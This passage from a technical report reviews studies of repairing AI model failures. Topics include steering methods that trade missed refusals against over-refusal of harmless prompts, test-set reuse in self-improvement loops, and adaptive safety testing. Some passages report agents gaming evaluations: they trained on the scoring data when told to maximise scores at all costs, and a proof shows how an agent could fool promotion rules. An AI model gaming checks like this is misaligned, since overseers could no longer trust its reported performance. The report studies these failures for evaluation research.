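Its exact size depends on which model writes the neighbours. CAST's preservation score on Llama 8B was 70.8% with neighbours written by Mistral Large and 60.6% with neighbours written by GPT-4o, while its correction score hardly changed. When scores were averaged over the four models, the methods ranked the same with either set of neighbours. WildGuard agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of 202 sampled answers. It missed more refusals than it wrongly reported, so the models may have refused slightly more of the harmless prompts than the scores indicate.

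Including the original prompt in the correction score makes little difference, because it is one of 20 prompts. Llama 8B must have refused between 80.5% and 85.8% of the 19 variants, however many of the original prompts CAST corrected.

Without steering, the model scored 31.2%. Every original prompt had produced a harmful answer, so almost all of that score must come from the variants, about a third of which the model already refused. Many of the failures therefore depended on the exact wording before anyone tried to fix them. If developers had tested the variants only after the fix, they would have credited it with these refusals too.

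CAST did worse on Gemma 3 4B, where the correction score rose only from 18.2% to 58.5% and the preservation score fell from 98.8% to 76.8%. The fix was both too narrow and too broad, so developers can't assume that making it stronger or weaker would solve the problem. The MMLU score again barely changed, falling by 0.52 points.

AlphaSteer did better on Qwen2.5 3B, where it raised the correction score from 40.1% to 92.5% and lowered preservation only from 98.6% to 94.2%. But on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, AlphaSteer's preservation score was 74.8%, while AST, which did the most damage on the four smaller models, scored 94.5%. Developers who move a fix from one model to another therefore have to test the neighbours again.

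General tests can also detect damage that tests on the neighbours miss. On Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer lowered the preservation score by 3.4 points and the MMLU score by 10.3 points.

The results also depend on the kind of harmless neighbour tested. With AlphaSteer, Llama 8B mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, and seldom refused those that shared its words. With CAST, Gemma 4B refused more of the prompts that shared its words. A set of harmless neighbours made only by reusing alarming words would have missed many of Llama 8B's mistaken refusals.

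These results don't show what happens when developers repair a single failure. Canesse and colleagues fitted each method once per model, on a pool of many prompts. CAST, for example, learned to recognise harmful prompts from 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless ones. They then chose the settings using separate prompts of the same types as those in the final test, including all three kinds of neighbour. A fix based on one failed wording would have much less data to generalise from and might well be narrower.

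### Rules, edits and further training

Murty, Manning and colleagues tested fixes on both kinds of neighbour in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), before chat models became common. They corrected a small text classifier with rules in plain English, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of the system estimated whether a rule applied to a text, and another determined what the rule implied. The researchers then measured how often the classifier followed a rule that applied and how often it left its prediction unchanged when the rule didn't apply.

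In artificial restaurant reviews, the system did both correctly every time. With the rule simply placed in front of the text, the classifier gave the right label in only 69% of cases where a rule applied, and changed its prediction in 36% of cases where it didn't. The model, T5-large, was far weaker than current ones at following instructions, so these percentages are poor evidence about system prompts today. But adding an instruction is still a common fix, and its effect on prompts it shouldn't affect is worth measuring.

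Li and colleagues show that a general rule can also affect current models too broadly. They inserted a sentence into the models' written reasoning saying that people or animals should take priority over property. In scenes where the person or animal faced little danger, the share of answers that dealt with them first was 19 to 38 percentage points higher than with a neutral sentence of the same length. A reminder of the physical risks lowered that share by at most 5.2 points. Putting the person or animal first isn't necessarily wrong, but a developer who added such a rule to protect people in real danger would also change the model's decisions in scenes like these.

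Model editing, which changes facts stored in a model's weights, has two standard measures that also apply here. Generality is whether an edit holds when a question about the same fact is reworded, and locality is whether unrelated facts stay the same. A fix with low generality is too narrow, and one with low locality is too broad. The right scope of a fix is less clear for behaviour such as refusal than for facts, because developers must decide which similar requests the model should refuse.

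Murty and colleagues also compared their rules with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. They used restaurant reviews with slang such as "bomb", and 67 control sentences with the same words in their ordinary sense. The classifier originally got all the control sentences right. The rules raised accuracy on the slang from 89.1% to 93.2% and caused no errors on the control sentences. Fine-tuning matched the rules on the slang with about 16 training examples, but accuracy on the control sentences then fell considerably as the researchers added examples, and varied widely between training runs.

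This shows that training on failures can produce a fix that is too broad, even as the score on those failures improves. It can't show how often that happens with large chat models, whose developers train on far more varied examples.

Fixes can behave differently together than they do alone. Murty and colleagues wrote seven rules to help a model decide whether a text describes two people as married. Used alone, six of the seven made the model less accurate. All seven together raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false detections, from 65.5 to 72.9. The system overestimated how often each rule applied, but with all seven available it could usually pick a more suitable one. Developers who check each fix only when they add it can't assume the results will still hold after they add the next one.

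Uppaal and colleagues investigated why models give unsafe answers to ambiguous requests. They showed each model the requests it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models usually chose the full answer, which suggests that they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe details the first time. More training in recognising risky requests might help the models that chose the full answer but would probably do less for GPT-5.4.

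OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 to give safe but useful answers to such requests, so this experiment is also an outside check on a fix made through training. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models for safe and helpful answers, but it scored only 0.56 out of 1. The experiment didn't include a version of the model without this training, so it can't show how much of the result is due to the training or how well the training carried over to the new test.

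Training can also change a model's explanation of a choice more than the choice itself. Li and colleagues compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The share of answers that put the low-risk person or animal first rose by three to four points, which could be chance. Among matched answers that made this choice, the share justified by a general rule about protection rose from 33% to 79% in one model and from 52% to 86% in the other. The training wasn't meant to fix this behaviour, but a grader that checks answers for the right principles could report a large change when the decisions had hardly changed, so it is safer to grade the decision itself.

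### Do failures move?

Developers sometimes worry that fixing a failure on one wording will only move it to another. The averages published by Canesse and colleagues don't show whether this happened. Llama 8B refused 31.2% of the harmful prompts before steering and failed to refuse 18.5% with CAST. The model could have refused all or none of that 18.5% before steering, so anywhere from zero to 18.5% of the harmful prompts could be new failures.

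CAST probably almost never turns a refusal into a harmful answer, because it either leaves the model alone or pushes it towards refusing. AdaSteer could more plausibly do so, since its second vector works against refusal. A fix made by training has no built-in direction, so it could change answers either way.

Failures that existed before a fix can easily look as if the fix moved them from one wording to another. In the five-form experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave a safe answer to the original form and an unsafe answer to another form for 34 of the 370 requests. If developers had fixed the original wordings and only then tested the other four, they would have found these 34 failures, even though they predated the fix.

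In the fine-tuning experiment with slang, the model did make new errors on sentences it had previously got right. But it made them by applying the correction where it didn't belong, so they are evidence that the fix was too broad. When a company replaces a whole model, some test items that used to pass also start to fail, but so much changes at once that it is hard to link a new failure to a particular fix.

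Direct evidence shows that fixes can be too narrow or too broad, but the claim that failures move to other wordings is plausible and largely untested. To test it, researchers would have to report how each prompt's result changed after the fix and compare this with how often results change between two runs of the old version.

### A neighbour test for the running example

In the running example, suppose that 12 of the 50 flattery items fail and the developers train the model to fix them. Once the new version is final, they test it on three sets of prompts:

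- The repaired items are the 12 that failed.
- The fresh phrasings are 100 new prompts about flawed work. Someone who hasn't seen the training examples writes them after the fix.
- The harmless neighbours are 100 prompts for which the model should not criticise. Some present sound plans in the same form as the flawed ones, and others use the same vocabulary in factual questions.

Each fresh phrasing and each harmless neighbour describes a different situation. If possible, more than one person or model should write them, because some PatchBench results changed by ten points depending on the author.

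The developers first run the old version on the fresh phrasings to divide them into those that it fails and those that it passes. They then run both versions on everything and use only these later runs for the comparison. This avoids regression to the mean. The results might look like this:

| Prompts | Number | Failures, old version | Failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired items | 12 | 10 | 0 |
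| Fresh phrasings that the old version failed at first | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Fresh phrasings that the old version passed at first | 70 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless neighbours | 100 | 2 | 11 |

The repaired items show only that the fix works on the wordings it was meant for. On 30 new phrasings of the prompts that originally failed, failures fell from 24 to 15. If 11 prompts improved and two got worse, the one-sided p-value is 1.1%, so the fix does carry over to other wordings. But it is too narrow, because it removed only a net nine of the 24 failures on the new phrasings, compared with all ten on the repaired items.

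The new version fails five of the 70 fresh phrasings that originally passed. The old version fails four of the same 70 when it runs again, so there is no sign that failures have moved. Without that second run, all five would have looked like failures that had moved. The results don't rule out movement, though. If four prompts fail only under the new version and three only under the old one, the Bonett–Price interval still extends to a rise of about eight percentage points in the failure rate. The developers would need about 250 such prompts to have an 80% chance of excluding a five-point rise when nothing has changed.

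Developers should use a non-inferiority test for the harmless neighbours. With a margin of five percentage points, about 100 prompts give an 80% chance of passing if the fix does no harm and about 2% of results change in each direction by chance. Here, failures rose from 2 to 11. If ten prompts fail only under the new version and one fails only under the old version, the one-sided p-value for an increase is 0.006. The fix is too broad as well as too narrow, and the developers should revise it.

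The test takes 524 answers, including the old version's first run on the fresh phrasings. Writing and checking 200 new prompts will usually take more effort than running them. The developers can then add these prompts to the suite, but if they use the results to revise the fix, they need new phrasings and new harmless neighbours to test the revision.

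## Experiments with development loops that reuse one test set

Writing new prompts after every revision is expensive, so developers usually test successive versions on the same items. Theory puts bounds on the harm this can do, but they are too loose to predict what happens in an ordinary project. To measure the harm directly, researchers let a search program or an AI agent improve a system using one test set, then check the result on data not used in the search. Several studies from 2026 do this, although none tests behaviours such as refusal or flattery.

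### How REUSE decides which changes to keep

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied agents that repeatedly modify an AI system and keep the changes that score better. Keeping a change is a promotion, and a promotion is false if the change doesn't improve the system on the whole population of tasks. False promotions have three sources:

- **Selection within a round.** An agent that tries eight changes and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky on the test items.
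- **Repeated testing.** The more rounds there are, the more chances a useless change has to pass.
- **Adaptive dependence.** The agent designs later changes in response to earlier results on the same items.

Adaptive dependence arises only when test items are reused. Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used fresh items, but ordinary methods such as Bonferroni's can correct for both.

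Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, limits adaptive dependence by withholding the test scores. After each round, the agent learns only whether REUSE promoted a change and, if so, which one. Even the Ladder and Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm release some scores. The agent can study a separate development set freely, but its later changes can depend on the test items only through the record of promotions, and there are few enough possible records to count.

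Suppose the loop has reached round t with p promotions so far, and the agent proposes K changes per round. The promotions could have happened in C(t − 1, p) different combinations of rounds, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each promotion could have been any of K changes, which multiplies the number of histories by K^p, and there are K new changes to test now. REUSE therefore gives each comparison an error allowance of:

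δ = α·w·v / [C(t − 1, p)·K^(p+1)]

Here α is the allowance for the whole project, such as 5%. The share for the round is w = 1/[t(t + 1)], and the share for the number of promotions is v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. Each set of shares adds up to at most one, so the probability of any false promotion, over all rounds and all possible histories, is at most α.

For example, in round 12, after three promotions, with one change per round and α = 0.05, w is 1/156 and v is 1/20. The three promotions could have happened in 165 combinations of the 11 earlier rounds. The allowance is therefore 0.05/(156 × 20 × 165), or about 1 in 10 million.

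REUSE uses half of this allowance for a one-sided sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. If the old and new versions get different results on 200 of 2,000 independent items, the new version must pass at least 138 of those 200 for REUSE to promote it. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require 113.

The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of items on which the versions differ and n is the number of items. In this example, it is about 4 points. It would be about 5 points with eight changes per round, and about 1.8 points with 10,000 items and one change per round.

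A single behaviour with 50 items is far too small for this. In round 12, REUSE would require at least 25 items to change, and if exactly 25 changed, all 25 would have to be new passes.

Some growth in the threshold is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent can fool rules whose thresholds grow too slowly, even if it sees only which changes are promoted. The agent combines a small real improvement with a useless variation so that the change passes only if the variation happens to suit the test items. After many rounds, it combines the variations that passed into one change, which has no real benefit but scores well because each part happens to suit those items. The proof covers one class of rules and uses graded scores, so it doesn't show what every pass/fail rule requires.

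REUSE's guarantee requires that the test items be a random sample from the population and that they influence development only through the promotion decisions. A suite of past failures that developers read and discuss meets neither condition. REUSE also handles only one score, and Sun and colleagues leave additional measures such as safety to future work.

### The REUSE trial

The trial used a standard classification task, predicting from terrain and soil data whether a piece of land has a particular type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a prediction program. Each method was run 30 times with a test set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. A promotion counted as false if it brought no gain on a separate set of 50,000 examples. The same 50,000 examples were also used to measure the final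 gain in accuracy.

| Method | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Gain (points) | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best score | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| McNemar test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| McNemar test with Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

When the loop simply picked the best score on 2,000 examples, nearly a fifth of the promotions were false. In this task, reusing the test set made the record of which changes had helped unreliable, but the final systems were as good as those from REUSE. The most harmful false promotion lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later improvements more than made up for such losses. The test set overstated the total gain by an average of 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 points with 10,000.

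The uncorrected 5% test produced only four false promotions in 30 runs, probably because most proposals were clearly worse than the current system or barely changed the predictions. If every proposal had been exactly as good as the current system, the test could have produced about 80 false promotions per run, since each run had up to 1,600 comparisons.

The trial doesn't show how much harm adaptive dependence did. The runs that used Bonferroni's correction, which doesn't account for this dependence, also had no false promotions. Selection and repeated testing could therefore explain most or all of the false promotions in the other runs.

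### Why REUSE gained more than Bonferroni's correction

With 1,600 possible comparisons, Bonferroni's correction gives each a significance level of about 0.003%. REUSE puts more of its allowance on the early rounds. If it tests one change at a time and promotes each one, the levels for the first four sign tests are about 0.6%, 0.07%, 0.02% and 0.006%. The level doesn't fall to about Bonferroni's until the fifth test.

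This helps when large improvements are easiest to find at the start. It also avoids reserving most of the allowance for comparisons that may never happen.

However, the early weighting probably explains only part of REUSE's advantage. In the REUSE runs, the agent first worked on each draft using 20,000 development examples, and it used the test set only for drafts that did well there. Ten additional runs with 2,000 test examples averaged 4.3 tests each. In the main trial, each REUSE promotion was worth about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for picking the best score, and larger gains are much easier to confirm.

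Sun and colleagues also tried a version of REUSE that tested one change in every round. With 2,000 examples it still had no false promotions, but it made only 1.0 promotion per run, fewer than the 1.3 with Bonferroni's correction. When they kept the drafts but spread the allowance evenly over the rounds, promotions fell from 2.9 to 2.3 per run, while the final gain was about the same (6.5 points compared with 6.4). That comparison had only ten runs per setting, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Testing rarely and only after screening on other data seems to have mattered more than exactly how the allowance was spread over the rounds.

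The comparison with Bonferroni's correction was also uneven. The agents in the other methods also saw accuracy on the development set, but they didn't have to pass the same screen before using the test set. A Bonferroni loop with that screen would probably have done better than 2.35 points.

Even with screening, the test is still needed when the development set is small. Another ten runs used a smaller development set of 500 examples, a looser screen and 10,000 test examples. REUSE rejected all nine changes that brought no gain, and none of its 47 promotions were false. Without the test, the loop made six false promotions, although the final accuracy was similar.

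REUSE is better at showing that a change helped than how much it helped. In the ten runs with default settings, its guaranteed lower bound on the total improvement averaged 0.74 points, while the actual improvement was 6.38 points.

### Reporting a score after searching for a prompt

Developers also search for better prompts, often by testing many automatically and reporting the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied how much that score overstates performance. They tested 11 open models on multiple-choice mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They ran two search methods, random search and the prompt-optimising software DSPy, with four budgets each, giving 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget.

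In each combination, the search used a small set of training questions and produced a shortlist of prompts. The researchers then scored the shortlist on separate questions. Their proposed method, SIREN, works as follows:

1. It freezes the shortlist, so that nobody can add prompts later.
2. It splits the separate questions at random into two halves.
3. It uses the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
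4. It applies those weights to the prompts' scores on the other half and takes the average.
5. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results.

A bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty, including the part from choosing the weights. The guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, not what would happen if the developers ran the whole search again.

The best prompt's score on all the separate questions exceeded the researchers' reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. The reference uses SIREN's own weighting, which at the standard setting gives a prompt that scores ten points higher only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and the best prompt may beat it partly because it is better, and not only through luck.

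Another method in the same experiment gives a fairer comparison. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten splits. The luck that helped a prompt win on the first half doesn't carry over to the second.

| Subject and search method | Best score, points above reference | Best prompt scored on the other half, points above reference | Difference |
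|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same questions seems to have inflated the result by a little under one point (last column). The true inflation may be slightly smaller, because choosing with only half the questions sometimes selects a worse prompt.

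The choice of reference also affects how often the best score is counted as wrong about whether tuning had helped. The best score differed from the reference on this in 67 of the 176 combinations, compared with 41 for the method that scores on the other half and nine for SIREN. SIREN's low count is unsurprising because the reference follows SIREN's rule.

With one DSPy budget in mathematics, for example, Yi-1.5's best tuned prompt was probably better than its default prompt, although the reference implied that tuning had made the model slightly worse. The default prompt scored 19.6%, the best tuned prompt 21.4% and the reference 19.3%. However, prompts chosen on one half of the questions averaged 21.1% on the other half.

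In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the best score overstated true performance by more as the number of prompts grew. When several prompts were nearly equal, choosing a single winner also produced nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for SIREN's weighted average.

### Tuning directly on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings by their test scores, though published code sometimes does it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect by training 36,000 models on two image or signal classification tasks and three language tasks. The models were small classifiers, including fine-tuned language models of up to about 142 million parameters.

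In each run, the researchers randomly split the data into training, validation and test sets, then trained one type of model with 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed. They compared the test accuracy of the model that did best on the validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set. The test-chosen model can't score lower, because it was picked for having the highest test accuracy. The researchers did 30 such runs for each of eight types of model on every task.

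Choosing models on the test set gave an average advantage of 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 0.7 to 1.6 on MNIST-1D (simplified digit recognition) and 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). When the researchers retested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images, those chosen on the test set did as well as the others, within the usual variation between runs. So the original CIFAR-10 advantage was mostly luck with the test images.

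The effect was small partly because both methods often chose the same model. They did so in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs and about 40% of the MNIST-1D runs, but in only about 12% of the MRPC runs. One combination of settings often did best on both sets, so chance had little influence on which model was chosen.

On most tasks, the advantage from choosing on the test set was smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy between runs. It still matters because it always raises the score, whereas random variation can raise or lower it. Averaging more runs reduces the variation but not this bias.

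When the researchers treated every type of model the same way, the rankings barely changed. The top model stayed the same on each of the five tasks. On two tasks, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, but their accuracies were too close to say which was better.

Tuning only one of two models on the test set could change which scores higher. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when developers tuned both on validation data. If they had tuned only RoBERTa on the test set, it would have scored 87.1% and appeared to lead. The same could happen when developers compare a heavily tuned new version with an old one they no longer work on.

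Random search is also a mild form of reuse, because it doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that do use them, including manual tuning, could inflate scores more. A follow-up with 100 combinations per run gave similar results, but it covered only one type of model. The study didn't test much larger searches or how inflation builds up when many teams use the same test set for years.

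### Agents with little or full access to the test data

Bertran and colleagues studied loops in which earlier scores guide later revisions. Their agents, versions of Claude Opus, wrote and revised training programs for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. With ordinary numerical feedback, the scores that guided the revisions stayed close to scores on hidden data, with no sign of growing overfitting, even when an agent made several hundred revisions.

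The researchers then told the agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well on the hidden data as agents that saw the scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, their scores on the feedback data and the hidden data differed by at most 1.9 points. Some of that gap would exist without any reuse, since two random sets of examples rarely give the same score.

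The agents could probably manage without scores because the useful changes, such as a different model design, had large effects. The agents also had plenty of training data to learn from. The agent in the REUSE trial also received detailed feedback, from its development set. Developers trying to fix flattery would likewise need some answers they can read, because they can't learn what went wrong from a bare "not promoted".

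New agents rebuilt the models from Bertran and colleagues' 32-token descriptions, and matched or came close to the original score for 38 of the 41 models that had set a new record. Without a description, the agents did only as well as the first model. In a language-modelling example, a 16-token description still worked, but an eight-token one, which left out details such as the batch size, did not.

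Giving the agents the feedback data itself had a very different effect. This stress test also instructed them to maximise the score at all costs, and some tasks deliberately included less data or wrong labels. The agents often trained directly on the examples later used to score them. At 38 of the 102 points where the score set a new record, it was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the score on hidden data.

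New agents given 128-token descriptions and no access to the feedback data fell short of those gains at all 38 overfitted points and at six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short description could therefore be a warning sign of overfitting.

But this check is too coarse for small gains. If the true accuracy is 80%, a model would have to score over 88% to count as overfitted, and a copy that scored about 76% would still count as matching an original that scored 80%. The experiment also can't completely rule out that the agents saw some of these public datasets during their own training.

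### When reuse inflates scores and when it changes the choice

The number of items explains much of the difference in inflation. Suppose developers try 30 equally good versions, any two of which give different results on 10% of the items. The version with the best score will appear about one point better than it really is on 2,000 independent items, and about six points better on 50. The experiments mostly used thousands of examples, so an inflation of around one point or less is not evidence that reuse inflates scores as little for a behaviour with 50 items.

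Whether the inflation leads to a wrong choice depends on the true differences between candidates. A version that is ten points better than the rest will usually win despite the noise. If the differences are under a point, luck can decide the winner, but a wrong choice then does little harm. Most of the false promotions in the REUSE trial involved such small differences. More serious errors come from comparing the winner of a long search with a version that was not selected this way, because only the winner's score is inflated.

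Reuse did little harm when the feedback set was large, the useful changes had big effects and the loop couldn't see the test items. Teams that maintain a behavioural suite often have few items per behaviour, make many fixes with small effects, and read the failed items before deciding what to change. Their access resembles that of the agents in the stress test, although they aren't trying to win by any means possible.

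None of the experiments covers that middle case. They also optimised one score at a time, so they didn't test the added risk of reporting a score for each behaviour. To measure how much honest fixing inflates scores on a behavioural suite, researchers would have to run such a loop with readable failures and dozens of behaviours, then test the final model on situations nobody had used.

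## Simulations of adaptive testing on recorded model answers

A suite that grows with every release also costs more to run, especially if people grade the answers. Adaptive testing, a method from education, needs fewer items because it chooses each one based on the model's earlier answers. After an item of medium difficulty, the model gets a harder one if it passed and an easier one if it failed.

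Adaptive testing differs from adaptive reuse because the model's answers determine only which item comes next, and the model stays the same until the test ends. A team can do both, and adaptive testing does not protect against the inflated scores that reuse can cause.

### How an adaptive test chooses an item

Most adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which puts models and items on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is:

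P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and a is its discrimination, how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. In a behavioural suite, "ability" can mean a tendency, such as how reliably a model avoids flattery.

The Fisher information of an item, a²P(1 − P), measures how much one answer would sharpen the estimate of θ. It is largest when P is one half, and close to zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail. Suppose the developers have three flattery items and start by assuming that θ is about 0, with a standard error of 1:

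| Item | a | b | Chance of passing at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.79 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 |

The test then goes as follows:

1. It gives the model item B, which has the most information.
2. It updates the estimate. If the model passes, the most probable θ is about 0.75, and if it fails, about −0.32.
3. It recalculates the information. After a pass, the harder item C is the better choice (0.28, against 0.22 for A). After a fail, it is item A (0.24, against 0.04 for C).
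4. It stops when the standard error is small enough. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, counting 1 for the starting assumption. A target of 0.3 takes at least 11 items with a = 2, or 41 items with a = 1.

The developers need to know a and b for every item beforehand, and they estimate them from the answers of many other models.

### Savings in three sets of simulations

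In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this procedure on six language models at many points during their training. They estimated the item parameters from 102 other models' answers to six public benchmarks. The table compares their method, Fluid Benchmarking, with two methods that choose items at random, one scoring models by plain accuracy and the other by estimated ability. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score jumps between successive training checkpoints, relative to its overall change. Lower values are better for both measures.

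| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, choosing them adaptively barely improved the ranks but still cut the fluctuation by more than half. Smoother scores are useful for comparing releases, because a random dip looks like a regression. Adaptive tests of 100 items also contained about 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random tests. Mislabelled questions usually discriminate poorly, so the method seldom picks them.

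Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a similar system, ATLAS, using answers from more than 3,000 models. It adds a third parameter for lucky guesses and stops testing once its estimate reaches a chosen precision. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items and estimated a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for 100 random items. On two other benchmarks, 48 and 70 adaptive items did about as well as 100 random ones, with errors of 2.3 and 4.8 points. ATLAS therefore saves far fewer items compared with a random sample than compared with the full benchmark, and errors of this size would hide a three-point decline.

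Safety tests may behave differently, because most models pass most items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. In each simulation they held out ten models, estimated the item parameters from the other models, and measured how well a short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. The adaptive test reached a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, on every benchmark except SafetyBench. The table shows the number of items at which it first reached that level.

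| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

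The saving on AIR-Bench is 99.9%, but running 38 random items also takes little compute, and they gave a correlation of 0.93. Random items did slightly better than adaptively selected ones on HarmBench. They did much better on SafetyBench, even when the researchers estimated ability from them using the same item parameters. The adaptive selection is probably at fault there, because with data from only 19 models, some items look highly discriminating by chance, and an adaptive test tends to select those items.

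A rank correlation of 0.90 is also a weak standard for comparing releases. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Successive versions of one model are likely to be adjacent in such a ranking, so a test could meet the standard and still reverse the comparison the developers care about.

Ability estimates spread out models that score near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, and Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart in ability. But those scores correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure per 1,000 items, so the difference is also obvious from counting failures.

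### What stored answers can't show

In all three studies, the researchers already had each model's answers to the items and simulated a shorter test by revealing only some of those answers. This lets them compare many methods on identical data without running the models again, but it leaves out several things that would happen in real use.

A simulation with one stored answer per item can't show how much the result would change if the model ran again. The short test and the full score also share answers, including any lucky ones and grading mistakes, so their agreement overstates how well a short test would predict a fresh run of the whole suite.

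Stored answers also don't show what developers would do with the results. None of the recorded models changed because of an adaptive test, so the simulations can't show whether a team that kept seeing the same few informative items would tune its model to those items.

The old item parameters may not fit future models either. Li and colleagues tested this on the ARC science questions by estimating the parameters from models released before May 2024 and applying them to 322 later ones. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all the items no earlier model passed get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't distinguish between them when a stronger model arrives. They recommend updating the parameters regularly.

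That requires many models. Fluid Benchmarking used 102, whereas a company has only ten versions of its own model by its tenth release. To get enough, it would have to run other developers' models on its suite, and their behaviour may not vary in the same way as that of its own versions.

### When one ability hides a dangerous failure

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability, θ, explains all the answers. Once θ is known, the result on one item should not help predict the result on another. Phrasing families violate this assumption, so a test that used several phrasings of one situation would underestimate its standard error and stop too early. Using one phrasing per situation avoids this.

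Developers can also check whether the statistical model as a whole fits the data. Li and colleagues did this with a statistic based on joint results on pairs of items, and by the usual conventions ATLAS had a good or acceptable fit on all five of its benchmarks. Developers can also estimate ability separately from two kinds of situation, such as flattery about someone's work and flattery about their beliefs. If the two estimates rank versions of the language model differently by more than their errors can explain, a single ability score isn't enough to describe those versions.

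Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from a single scale for all six benchmarks than from a separate scale for each. Statistical models with several abilities per benchmark also did worse, although 102 language models may be too few to estimate those abilities well. Spagliardi and colleagues doubt that safety is one trait, since a model may refuse direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document. Their analysis also reduced graded judgments to safe or unsafe, which discards information about how severe each failure was.

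A single ability score can fit well on average and still hide the failure that matters most. For versions that answer the same items, the two-parameter estimate of θ depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items each version passes. If a new version starts helping with a nerve-agent request that every earlier model refused, but also passes for the first time a difficult item with the same discrimination, its estimated ability doesn't change.

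An adaptive test would probably not select the nerve agent item. Suppose the item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = −3, and the model's ability is 1. The predicted chance of passing is 99.75%, so the item's information is about 0.006, a hundredth of what a well-matched item with the same discrimination would give. ATLAS goes further and deletes any item that more than 95% of models pass. Deleting these items is sensible for ranking models, but a regression suite consists largely of items that the model should always pass. Developers who use adaptive testing would have to run all of the most serious items each time and look at each failure separately.

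### Predicting a full score from a few items

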